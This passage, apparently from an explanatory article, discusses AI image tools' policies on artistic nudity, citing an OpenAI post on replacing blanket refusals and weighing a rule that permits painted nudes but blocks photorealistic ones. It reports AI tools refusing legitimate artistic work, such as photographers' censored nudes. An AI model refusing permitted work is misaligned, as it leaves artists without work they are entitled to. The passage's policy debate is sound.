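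Some people at AI companies are also concerned about blanket rules. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, a post on Reservoir Samples, OpenAI's head of model behaviour wrote that the company was replacing blanket refusals with a more precise effort to prevent real-world harm. She added that AI company employees should not decide what others may create. The post does not mention artistic nudity.

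A developer could allow nudes that look like paintings, drawings or statues of adults and block those that look like photographs. The European Union's ban draws a similar line, because it covers only realistic pictures of identifiable people. Such a rule would allow nudes like Botticelli's and Modigliani's and make convincing deepfakes harder to produce. It would not help Williams, who suggested that Adobe verify professional photographers instead. It also would not help most of the artists who worked with Don't Delete Art, because about 96 of their 143 censored works were photographs or drawings that could pass for photographs.
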